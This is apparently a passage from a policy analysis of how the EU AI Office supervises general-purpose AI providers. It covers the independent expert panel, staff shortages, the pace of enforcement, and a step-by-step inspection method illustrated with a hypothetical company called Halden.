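A panel of 60 independent experts also helps the AI Office. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's page on the panel, and most are academics. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a possible systemic risk if a simple majority of its members agrees. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert lets the Commission use its powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures. The panel can also start the process of seeking information from a provider if a third of its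 members agree.

The panel has already influenced enforcement by contributing questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, after a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. At its meeting on 23 November, it discussed initial work on evaluations and on cyber, manipulation, weapons-related and loss-of-control risks. Corporate governance was not among the listed areas. Experts in those fields can tell whether a test was too easy, but the AI Office may need auditors or specialists in company law to establish why nobody at the company objected to it.

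### Staff and pace

The AI Office has few people for this work. In July 2026, Stan put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 staff. That is four or five people per company if the unit covers only Meta and the seven signatories that probably have models with systemic risk, and fewer if it also covers smaller or Chinese developers. Pisonero Hernández, of the news service Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Some people are probably included in both figures.

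Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for outside contractors to help monitor compliance and assess risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Contractors can run model tests, but judging whether a risk officer is independent takes repeated contact with the company, which is harder to outsource.

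Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed a more ambitious solution, which is to put EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Officials who worked there would soon learn whom the researchers consult before a difficult decision and whom they avoid. But the teams would need years of staff time that the AI Office does not have, and they might grow too close to the people they were supposed to check.

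*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The Commission says it has begun enforcing the rules and will go further if necessary. Virkkunen pledged in the autumn to continue enforcement. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

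The AI Office is moving at a similar speed to the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and with a smaller staff, so the complaint about its pace is only partly fair. The Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining the power to do so, and follow-up questions within about seven weeks. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first cases within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but imposed no fines in those cases during the first year.

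The complaint about resources is more convincing, particularly for Commitment 8. With so few people, the AI Office will prioritize models that break into other companies' systems. A risk committee that meets too rarely causes no visible harm until something goes wrong, so the office can easily postpone checking it.

### How an inspector could test an assignment

An inspector can do a lot with a few well-chosen decisions. Reading every policy would take months, and the policies mostly describe what should happen. Tracing one release from the first test to the final approval shows who was consulted, who had a choice and who learned of it afterwards. The following steps would work within the AI Office's existing powers:

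1. List who held each of the four responsibilities on particular dates, using every version of the Framework and its changelog. Ask for names, including deputies and the dates of any vacancies.
2. Choose four or five decisions without letting the company select them. They should include a test result just below a limit, a delayed release and an incident that the company decided not to report.
3. Ask for records made at the time, such as test logs, messages, approvals and the papers sent to the board committee. Treat a summary written for the AI Office as an explanation of these records and not as a substitute.
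4. Put the records in order of time. If the committee received the risk assessment the day after the release, it could not have influenced the decision.
5. Interview the owner, the monitor, one of the testers and a committee member separately. Ask each of them who could have stopped the release. The interviews are voluntary, but a refusal is worth noting.
6. Find an objection and follow it to the end. If the company has no recorded objections from a whole year, ask junior staff why.
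7. Compare what the monitor and the auditors requested in staff and computing power with what they received.

Martino Lena's article mentions two decisions that would make good samples. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the inspector would want to know who made them, whether anyone outside research and products examined them first, and whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust heard about them in time to object.

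Suppose the inspector applies these steps to Halden, in a version of events in which the second round of hacking tests never took place:

| Evidence | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Framework | The chief risk officer monitors systemic risk and can order more tests |
| Test log | The model solved 11 of 20 exercises, one short of the limit, with 10 attempts at each |
| Message from a tester to the chief risk officer | Ten attempts are probably too few |
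| Minutes of the risk committee | The model is "below the limit"; there is no mention of the tester's doubt |
| Interview with the chief risk officer | The chief scientist had no computing power to spare before the launch |

Halden's Framework describes all four of the standard arrangements, and the tester's warning reached the right person, the chief risk officer. She or he could not act on it because the chief scientist controlled the computers, and did not tell the committee. The main fault is therefore in the allocation of resources, which Measure 8.2 covers, and someone who read only the organisation chart would have missed it.

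The inspector can also link the fault to Article 55 of the Act, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation, because Halden released a model after a test that its own staff considered too weak. A technical compliance dialogue might settle the matter. Halden could repeat the test with 100 attempts at each exercise, reserve computing power for the chief risk officer, and let testers send their doubts straight to the committee. If Halden refused, the AI Office could demand access to the model under Article 92 and run the exercises itself.
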